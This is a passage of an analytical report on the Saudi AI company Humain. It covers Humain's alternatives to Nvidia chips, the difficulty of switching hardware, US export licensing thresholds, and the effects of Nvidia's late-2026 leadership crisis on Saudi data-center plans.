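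Groq's chips reached Humain mostly through Aramco, whose contribution to the company included a data center with 19,000 of them. That number is misleading because a Groq chip of that generation, which is fast because it keeps its part of the model in on-chip memory, has only 230 megabytes of this memory. An MI355X has 288 gigabytes, so 15 of them can hold about as much as all 19,000 Groq chips. At a few hundred watts per card, the Groq site would need around 5 MW. Neither Humain nor Aramco seems to have published how much of the site is in use.

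Groq is also a weaker alternative to Nvidia than it was when Humain signed with it. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder and several other senior staff. Groq still operates as a separate company.

Amazon plans to install its Trainium chips alongside Nvidia's in the AI Zone in Riyadh, but it hasn't said how it will divide the 50 MW planned there by 2028 between the two. Amazon designs Trainium mainly for its own cloud, so Humain mainly gets computing capacity to resell, rather than chips for its own servers.

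| Supplier | Planned | Running |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Up to 84 MW by August 2027; earlier plans for 500 MW and up to 600,000 chips | 1.1 MW in September 2026 |
| AMD, with Cisco | Up to 250 MW from 2027; up to 1 GW by 2030 | Live since August 2026, size not public; about 30 MW if all 13,000 GPUs planned for 2026 are installed |
| Qualcomm | 200 MW, starting in 2026 | Size not public; the 1,024 AI 100 cards would use about 0.15 MW |
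| Groq | No public target in megawatts | Size not public; about 5 MW if all 19,000 chips are in use |
| Amazon (Trainium) | Part of up to 50 MW by 2028 | None announced |

AMD's 1 GW and Qualcomm's 200 MW add up to almost two thirds of the 1.9 GW of computing that Humain wanted by 2030. The 600,000 Nvidia chips would need another 1.4 to 2 GW, though some of the chips are for the United States. Humain has announced more chips than it needs for that target, so it can favor whichever supplier delivers.

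### Moving to another make of chip

How hard it is to leave Nvidia's CUDA software depends on how the customer wrote its code. Developers build most AI models with a toolkit such as PyTorch, which does its arithmetic with small programs called kernels that run on the chip. AMD supplies its own kernels through ROCm, its open alternative to CUDA, so ordinary PyTorch code often runs on AMD's GPUs with few changes.

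Kernels that developers wrote themselves to get more speed from Nvidia's chips are harder to convert. AMD has a tool that converts much of this code automatically, and AI coding agents can do much of the rest. But engineers still have to tune the new kernels for a chip with a different design and check that their results are correct.

Qualcomm's accelerators have less in common with Nvidia's GPUs, and engineers have to use Qualcomm's software to prepare each model to run on them. Qualcomm (2025) announced plans for an engineering center at Humain in Riyadh to support the 200 MW rollout. The announcement is surely partly publicity, but it also suggests that Humain needs specialists nearby to get the systems working.

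Humain would have to change the network too. Nvidia connects the GPUs inside its large racks with its own technology, NVLink, and often uses InfiniBand between racks. The AMD system in Saudi Arabia uses Cisco's Ethernet switches. Many companies support the Ethernet standard, so Humain could later replace Cisco more easily than it could replace InfiniBand. But Humain can't practically combine GPUs from Nvidia and AMD in one large training cluster, so it will have separate pools of chips. Idle capacity in one pool won't necessarily help a customer who needs the other.

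The racks also differ in size. AMD's Helios rack, designed for the MI400 series, is about twice as wide as a standard one. An operator that has laid out a hall's floor, power and cooling pipes for Nvidia's racks would have to redo some of that work. Switching is therefore much cheaper before Humain fits out a building than after.

The 500 MW center for xAI is meant to have Nvidia chips, and Humain's unnamed US customer has chosen Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. If Nvidia couldn't deliver, Humain would need these customers' agreement to use AMD's chips instead.

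Humain and AMD also offer "AI in a Box", a ready-made system for Saudi companies that are just starting to use AI. These customers don't need to know which chips it contains. A bank that buys one wants a working chatbot or fraud detector, and probably has no CUDA code to rewrite.

### Training is harder to move than inference

The chips in a training run have to wait for one another's results, so one slow kernel or unreliable network link can hold up all of them. A small arithmetic error can also spoil the model without causing an obvious failure, and the developer may not notice until after spending millions of dollars. Developers whose training systems work on Nvidia's chips therefore have good reason not to change them.

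Inference is easier to move to different chips than training because a few chips can hold a complete copy of the model, and each copy can answer requests independently. Meta's Llama 405B has 405 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, which take up 405 gigabytes at one byte each. Two of AMD's MI355X chips have 576 gigabytes of memory between them, which leaves room for the data the model needs to keep track of conversations. Humain could move one copy at a time to AMD's chips, compare its answers with the old system's, and move it back if something went wrong.

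Widely used programs for serving models support chips from several companies. Customers who send questions over the internet see only the answers, how long they take and the price.

Most of Humain's alternatives to Nvidia's chips are for inference. Qualcomm designed the AI200 and AI250 specifically for it, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), and Groq's chips only run inference. AMD's GPUs and Amazon's Trainium can also train models. If Nvidia's deliveries stopped, Humain could probably keep running its Arabic model for Saudi ministries on other chips, but it would have more trouble keeping a customer that wanted to train a leading model.

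### Other American chips need the same licenses

A second American supplier protects Humain against problems specific to Nvidia, such as a shortage of its chips, a price increase or a pause in shipments while Nvidia checks its compliance. But a disruption in Taiwan could stop supplies from both Nvidia and AMD, because both rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make their most advanced chips.

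It offers little protection against a decision in Washington, because the main licensing threshold, a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, is the same whoever makes the chip. These scores use the speeds that the companies advertise:

| Chip | Trillions of operations per second | TPP | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI400 series, top model | About 40,000 (4-bit) | About 160,000 | 33 times |
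| AMD MI355X | About 10,100 (6-bit) | About 60,000 | 13 times |
| Amazon Trainium3 | About 2,500 (8-bit) | About 20,000 | 4 times |
| Groq, first generation | 750 (8-bit) | 6,000 | 1.25 times |
| Qualcomm AI 100 | Up to 400 (8-bit) | 3,200 | Two thirds |

The MI355X has about the same score as Nvidia's GB300. Only the AI 100 is below the main threshold, and it might still need a license under the lower thresholds for small, fast chips. The AI200 very probably needs a license, because it is meant to compete with Nvidia's products.

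AMD's chips may count toward the same allowance as Nvidia's. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized "advanced American semiconductors" equivalent to 35,000 GB300s, without limiting them to one manufacturer. If AMD's 13,000 GPUs count toward that total along with the 18,000 GB300s from Humain's first Nvidia order, only about 4,000 remain, too few for the 6,000 B300s in the October 2026 deal. But AMD may have a separate license. Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN* reports that Amin described the approvals as being for Nvidia's GPUs.

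The chips for the 250 MW planned for 2027 will almost certainly need a new license. If MI400 chips need as much power per GPU as Humain's Vera Rubin systems, 250 MW would run about 76,000 of them. That is more than twice the authorized number of chips and nearly six times the authorized TPP. AMD lists export rules and licensing requirements among the risks to its forecasts.

Having more suppliers gives Humain more allies in Washington. AMD and Cisco planned to invest in the joint venture, and they would lose business if the US government refused the license. They can lobby for Saudi exports without Nvidia's current political trouble, though lobbying can't guarantee a license.

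Buying from a European or South Korean company probably wouldn't avoid the problem either, because the foreign direct product rule could apply to its chips.

### Huawei

The Chinese company Huawei makes the most plausible alternative to American AI chips. In 2025 it was selling CloudMatrix 384, a system that connects 384 of its Ascend 910C chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that the system had about 1.7 times the computing power of an Nvidia rack with 72 Blackwell GPUs but used almost four times the electricity. It therefore needed about 2.3 times as much electricity for the same amount of computing.

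Saudi Arabia could tolerate the higher power use of Huawei's systems better than most countries, because electricity is a small part of a data center's cost. Construction would be a bigger problem. Matching a 100 MW Nvidia site would take about 230 MW of Huawei's systems, and at $10 million per megawatt, the extra 130 MW would cost $1.3 billion to build. Both companies have since announced newer chips, so the ratio may have changed.

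Huawei's limited supply is another obstacle. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, mostly for customers in China. Its output has probably grown since then, but a Saudi order for hundreds of thousands of chips would compete with orders from Chinese companies, which can't freely buy Nvidia's best chips.

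Humain has promised never to buy from Huawei. Amin said in October 2025 that this was one of the guarantees he had given US officials to obtain American chips, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). The Commerce Department authorized Humain's chips three weeks later.

The promise may be a condition of the license, but this isn't publicly known. The Edge Singapore reported that the US agreements with Saudi Arabia and the UAE include terms against diverting technology to foreign adversaries, and that people familiar with the agreements wouldn't discuss the conditions for each company. Amin also spoke only for Humain, and other Saudi organizations can use Huawei's services through the cloud region it opened in Riyadh in 2023.

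The UAE's experience suggests how seriously US officials take such a promise. The Emirati company G42 agreed to divest from Huawei, which cleared the way for a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in April 2024. Even then, Kahn reported, both companies complained that the Commerce Department was slow to approve Nvidia chips for G42.

Simply using Huawei's chips could also break US law. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that "using Huawei Ascend chips anywhere in the world violates U.S. export controls", as Fortune (2025) reported. The department soon softened this to a warning about the risks. It reasoned that Huawei had probably used American technology without permission to develop or make the chips, so anyone who knowingly used them might also be violating the law.

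If Humain ordered chips from Huawei, it could therefore lose most of its other suppliers. BIS could revoke its licenses or refuse new ones for chips from Nvidia, AMD or Qualcomm. Humain would be trading access to well over 500 MW of planned American systems for less efficient chips that Huawei might not be able to deliver in large numbers.

Saudi officials could still bargain with the US by raising the possibility of buying Chinese chips. Some opponents of tight US controls argue that refusing chips to friendly countries pushes them toward China, and a US government that wants to sell American technology has some reason to listen. But the threat isn't very credible while Humain's plans depend so heavily on American chips.

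## What the crisis changed for Saudi Arabia

By 6 December 2026, nobody seems to have publicly identified a Saudi chip order, export license or data center that the crisis at Nvidia had delayed or canceled. Humain had also not announced a new license, a large delivery or an opening since Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November. Only 24 days had passed since then, and Humain publishes so little about its deliveries that a short delay could easily go unnoticed.

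Analysts made several predictions while Huang was out of the job. For the Fortune article of 18 November, Hancock interviewed Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, both Washington think tanks. The next day, The National published Cabral (2026), *How Jensen Huang's exit could reshape the AI power game*, with a photo caption saying that analysts thought Huang was unlikely to return. He returned four days after the article was published. EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s CEO Transition Puts Gulf Deals and China Strategy in Focus* (2026) summarized the views of Irina Tsukerman, a geopolitical analyst, and Linda Sui, the founder of Smart Analytics Global, from The National's article.

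| How the crisis could reach Saudi Arabia | Prediction in mid-November | What would show it to be right | Known by 6 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia delays contracted chips | Nvidia will honor its contracts (Soliman, Winter-Levy, Sui) | The B300 chips start arriving by the end of December | No public information on the B300s |
| Gulf leaders lose their tie to Huang | Less momentum and fewer big announcements (Soliman, Winter-Levy) | A long gap before the next Saudi deal | Huang returned after 11 days |
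| Nvidia checks customers more strictly | More end-use checks (Winter-Levy) | New requirements for foreign buyers | Nvidia announced some on 30 November |
| US officials license exports more slowly | Harder talks with Washington (Tsukerman) | Late, refused or more restrictive licenses | No public information on Saudi licenses |

### The chips Humain has already ordered

Soliman told Hancock that Nvidia's relationship with the Gulf was "pretty solid and institutional" because the deals with Humain and the Emirati company G42 were based on agreements between governments. Winter-Levy and Sui also expected existing deals to hold.

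Humain's planned deployment of 6,000 Nvidia B300 chips is the best test of whether the crisis has affected Saudi Arabia's data-center plans. The deployment was due to begin in the fourth quarter of 2026, so Humain still has until 31 December to start on time. Neither Humain nor Nvidia seems to have said whether any of the chips have arrived.

Nvidia itself expected no general disruption. On 17 November, with Colette Kress in charge, the company forecast revenue of $130 billion for the current quarter, up from $115.8 billion in the previous one. Because the current quarter is a week longer, revenue per week would rise by only about 4%. Harvey Jones, who chairs the board, said customer commitments would proceed without interruption, EconoTimes reported.

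These figures are too coarse to show what will happen to a customer of Humain's size. Based on the Saudi cost estimates for chips and other equipment, the 14 MW of B300 systems would cost roughly $160 million to $460 million, less than 0.4% of Nvidia's forecast. Because the forecast has a margin of 3%, or $3.9 billion, either way, Nvidia could postpone Humain's whole order and still meet the forecast.

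The prediction that Nvidia will honor its contracts also covers only part of Humain's plan, because 70 of the 84 MW in the October deal still needed final agreements when Humain announced it. Tsukerman's warning that a change of leadership might slow negotiations over computing facilities in the Gulf is more relevant to those 70 MW. The National didn't identify any project whose schedule had changed, according to EconoTimes. A signed agreement for the 50 MW of Vera Rubin systems would be good evidence that the crisis hadn't stopped the negotiations, but neither company seems to have announced one.

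If the B300s arrive late, the crisis may not be the reason. Humain's first centers in Riyadh and Dammam had apparently missed their planned openings months before Huang resigned. Blaming Nvidia would require evidence that it held back chips that had a license and a finished building ready for them. Nvidia's review of certain shipments in Taiwan could cause such a delay, but no public information connects the review to Humain's order.

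### Huang's ties to Gulf leaders

Huang was one of a small group of American technology leaders who met Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman during his White House visit in November 2025. Winter-Levy described Huang to Hancock as "the public face of Nvidia's sovereign AI pitch" and thought his relationships with Gulf leaders would be hard to replace quickly. Soliman expected the overall direction to stay the same but thought losing Huang as the "main driver" would have an impact. Sui thought Nvidia might expand its influence abroad more slowly.

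These predictions depended on Huang's absence, which ended on 23 November when the board reinstated him. His eleven days away were too short to test them. Nvidia and Humain had announced their three large plans an average of nearly nine months apart, so they probably would not have announced another in that time even if he had stayed.

Huang may be less useful to Saudi Arabia than he was, though, because part of his value lay in his standing in Washington. President Trump still supports him and defended him again on 4 December, but his position in Congress is much worse. Arab News' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reported that he testified amid accusations of compromising national security. If Humain needed help with a delayed license next spring, a call from Huang to the White House might still work, but his public support could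 draw attention from lawmakers who distrust him.

Huang could also lose the job again. *Jensen Huang 'honoured to return' to Nvidia* (Combs 2026) reports that he returned during an ongoing investigation. If the lawyers find that he broke the law or company policy, the directors would have to decide again whether to keep him, and the mid-November predictions about his absence would become relevant again.

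Winter-Levy expects "fewer splashy announcements of new deals", and Huang's absence isn't the only reason to expect this. A company under investigation over its foreign customers has good reason to avoid publicity about them, whoever runs it. But at the average interval so far, the next big announcement with Humain would come in about July 2027, so it will take at least that long to tell whether Nvidia has become quieter about Saudi Arabia.

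### Stricter checks at Nvidia

Winter-Levy also expected Nvidia to focus more on compliance and end-use checks, in which a seller or official confirms that a buyer is using a product as promised. This prediction has come true most clearly. According to Hancock, Winter-Levy thought the change of leadership would make Nvidia more cautious, but the company announced most of its new measures after Huang returned. The scandal and pressure from Congress probably mattered more than who was chief executive.

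Nvidia announced the measures on 30 November, the day before Huang testified to House members. It said in its press release that it would require GPU rental companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tracking software, apply the new US remote-access rule worldwide, and keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. It is also creating a team to assess the national security risk of its products, services and customers, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

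Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as a free tool, so only the requirement to use it is new. The tool relies partly on cryptography to check that a GPU is genuine. In systems like this, the chip usually signs its replies with a secret key it holds, which makes it hard for an operator to pass off one machine as another. Nvidia said the tool covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs, which is a small share of the total. Nvidia's data center sales came to $107.6 billion in the last quarter alone, which would be more than a million GPUs even if each one brought in $100,000, including its networking and other equipment.

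Richard Rudometkin, sales chief at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that has been an Nvidia partner, told Martin he would gladly promise to use the tool if it helped his customers get approved. But he called the new US rules "another hurdle" for customers in Malaysia who had already passed screening. Saudi buyers should notice less change, since they already needed licenses.

For US government audits, the tool would let an American company verify the location of chips that the Saudi Ministry of Commerce uses. This doesn't require access to the ministry's data, but it would give the US government more oversight of a system that Saudi Arabia wanted partly so that it could control its own computing.

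Nvidia's new team may also ask who rents Humain's chips. A well-known American customer would probably cause little concern, while Aramco's open use of Chinese AI models might raise more questions. There is no public sign yet that Nvidia has asked Humain for anything new.

The stricter approach will probably last. Al-Eqtisadiah's *"إنفيديا" تشدد ضوابط تصدير رقائقها قبيل مثول هوانج أمام الكونجرس* (2026) described it as a move away from Nvidia's earlier opposition to restrictions. The newspaper also cited a Semafor report that directors were considering enlarging the board or replacing some members, after criticism of how they had handled Huang's departure and return. New directors would have little reason to relax the checks. However, the compliance chief Nvidia is hiring will report to both Huang and the board, so Huang will have some authority over the person who checks the company's sales.

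### Licensing in Washington

Gulf governments were more worried about US officials than about Nvidia, according to Hancock. Tsukerman thought talks with Washington over advanced processors might become harder. Huang's return doesn't remove this risk, which comes from the fear that chips are reaching China, and investigations into that continue. The case for caution grew stronger in early December, when Huang testified that he believed smuggling was happening and Nvidia disclosed the weaknesses in its internal controls.

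The lack of news since November is almost no evidence of whether licensing has slowed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps most licensing decisions confidential, so a slowdown would be hard to see from outside. It is also too early to look for one. If an exporter had applied for a Saudi license on the day Huang resigned, BIS could take until 10 February 2027 without exceeding its 90-day limit, and longer if it had questions.

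The indirect evidence is mixed. On 22 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration needed more information about Nvidia's chip sales to China, according to Arab News' *US seeks answers on Nvidia’s sale of chips to China, Bessent says* (2026). The Treasury helped write the new chip rule, so Bessent's doubts could also affect exports to other countries. Officials still waiting for answers from Nvidia may hesitate to approve another large export of its chips.

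Two days earlier, Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026) had suggested the opposite. If the US government is willing to license some chips for Chinese companies, it would be odd to refuse a partner such as Saudi Arabia. But the approvals may date from before the scandal, and they may cover weaker chips than the ones Humain wants, so they don't show that officials carried on as normal after 12 November.

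Soliman's point about agreements between governments is reassuring if the trouble is inside Nvidia, but less so if it is in Washington, because the US government also issues the licenses. The crown prince can raise a delayed license with Trump directly, which few of Nvidia's customers could do. But that may not help much if US officials come to see Saudi Arabia as a route for chips to reach China.

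The first real test will probably come in spring 2027. Humain's unnamed US customer is due to get its Vera Rubin systems in June. Humain's first Nvidia shipment arrived 40 days after the Commerce Department authorized exports to the company. At that pace, the exporter would need a license by about 20 April for the chips to arrive by the start of June, and earlier to leave time for installation. The customer may already have its own license, in which case the systems for Humain's cloud, due in July or August, would be a better test.

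### Whether the scandal caused the new chip rule

BIS released its chip rule on 15 November, three days after Huang resigned. Both Arab News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) and the headline of Combs (2026), *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule*, mention that the rule followed his resignation. That order is correct, but it doesn't show that one caused the other.

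BIS almost certainly spent more than three days writing the rule. It limits remote use, extends license requirements to five more countries, and changes the checks that chip factories must make on chip designers. The Treasury and the National Security Council also helped write it. Even if the work had begun with the first reports about Huang in early November, two weeks would have been very little time for all this.

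Officials had also been working on parts of the rule for much longer. The Trump administration promised to replace the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025. That July, Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a rule to restrict AI chip exports to Malaysia and Thailand, two of the five countries in the final version. The House of Representatives had already passed a bill to control remote access in September 2024.

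Morrison Foerster wrote that some of the rule's changes were "generally anticipated" but others were not, so BIS could have added something late because of the scandal. US officials had worried about chips passing through Singapore long before November 2026, so Singapore's inclusion need not be a response to the scandal, even though Megaspeed is based there. No dated draft that would settle the question seems to be public.

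Al-Eqtisadiah reported that the United States restricted China's remote use of chips in response to reports that Nvidia's technology had reached data centers in China illegally, and to the anger those reports provoked in Washington. It says separately that Huang's affair drew more attention to the issue and led Congress to question him, but it doesn't claim that BIS wrote the rule because of the affair.

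The scandal may well have affected the timing. BIS released the long technical rule on Sunday 15 November, an unusual day for an agency to do so, and didn't file it for public inspection until Monday. Somebody may have wanted it out quickly. Morrison Foerster noted predictions of intense congressional oversight of the administration's approach to chip diversion, and an administration that expected hostile hearings would have had a good reason to bring forward a nearly finished rule. It could also have planned the date weeks earlier, perhaps choosing a weekend to give markets time to react.

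Most likely, the rule was coming anyway and the scandal brought it out somewhat sooner. The difference is small for Saudi Arabia because the rule mainly matters if Humain wants Chinese customers, and BIS had reasons to restrict those customers before the scandal.

### The Saudi response

Humain, the Public Investment Fund and Saudi ministers do not seem to have commented publicly on the crisis since 12 November. They may not be worried, but they also have little to gain from discussing a spy scandal while they depend on US export licenses, especially when the president supports Huang and many members of Congress don't.

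Humain held a press event on the evening of 11 November, the day Nvidia's board accepted Huang's resignation and the day before the resignation became public. Alhamawi (2026) reported in *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027* that a 3-trillion-parameter AI model, described as the world's largest open-weight model, would be available in Saudi Arabia in December. Humain also plans to launch a learning platform, HUMAIN+, in 2027.

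The December launch would be a poor test of whether Nvidia is still delivering, because Humain could launch the model without any new chips. At one byte per parameter, the model needs about 3,000 gigabytes of memory. A B300 has nearly 300, so two eight-GPU servers could hold a copy, with room for users' conversations. Humain already had about 60 such servers in September, though it would need more copies of the model to serve a large number of people.

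At the event, Humain also promised to own its entire "stack", the layers of technology behind an AI service, and to engineer, build and operate it in the kingdom, although this can't include the American GPUs.

On 24 November, *US Tech Stock Rebound Opens Opportunities for Saudi Companies* (2026), in the Saudi-owned newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, reported that Huang's return had revived confidence in AI shares and singled out Humain as a company to watch. Humain's planned data center fund and share sale would both be harder if investors lost interest in AI.

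There is no public sign that the crisis changed either plan. The share sale had no announced date to postpone. An effect may appear sooner in the fund. If foreign investors stay away from the fund, the reason could be concern about Nvidia and US licenses, but it could also be the war with Iran or the shortage of customers with binding contracts.
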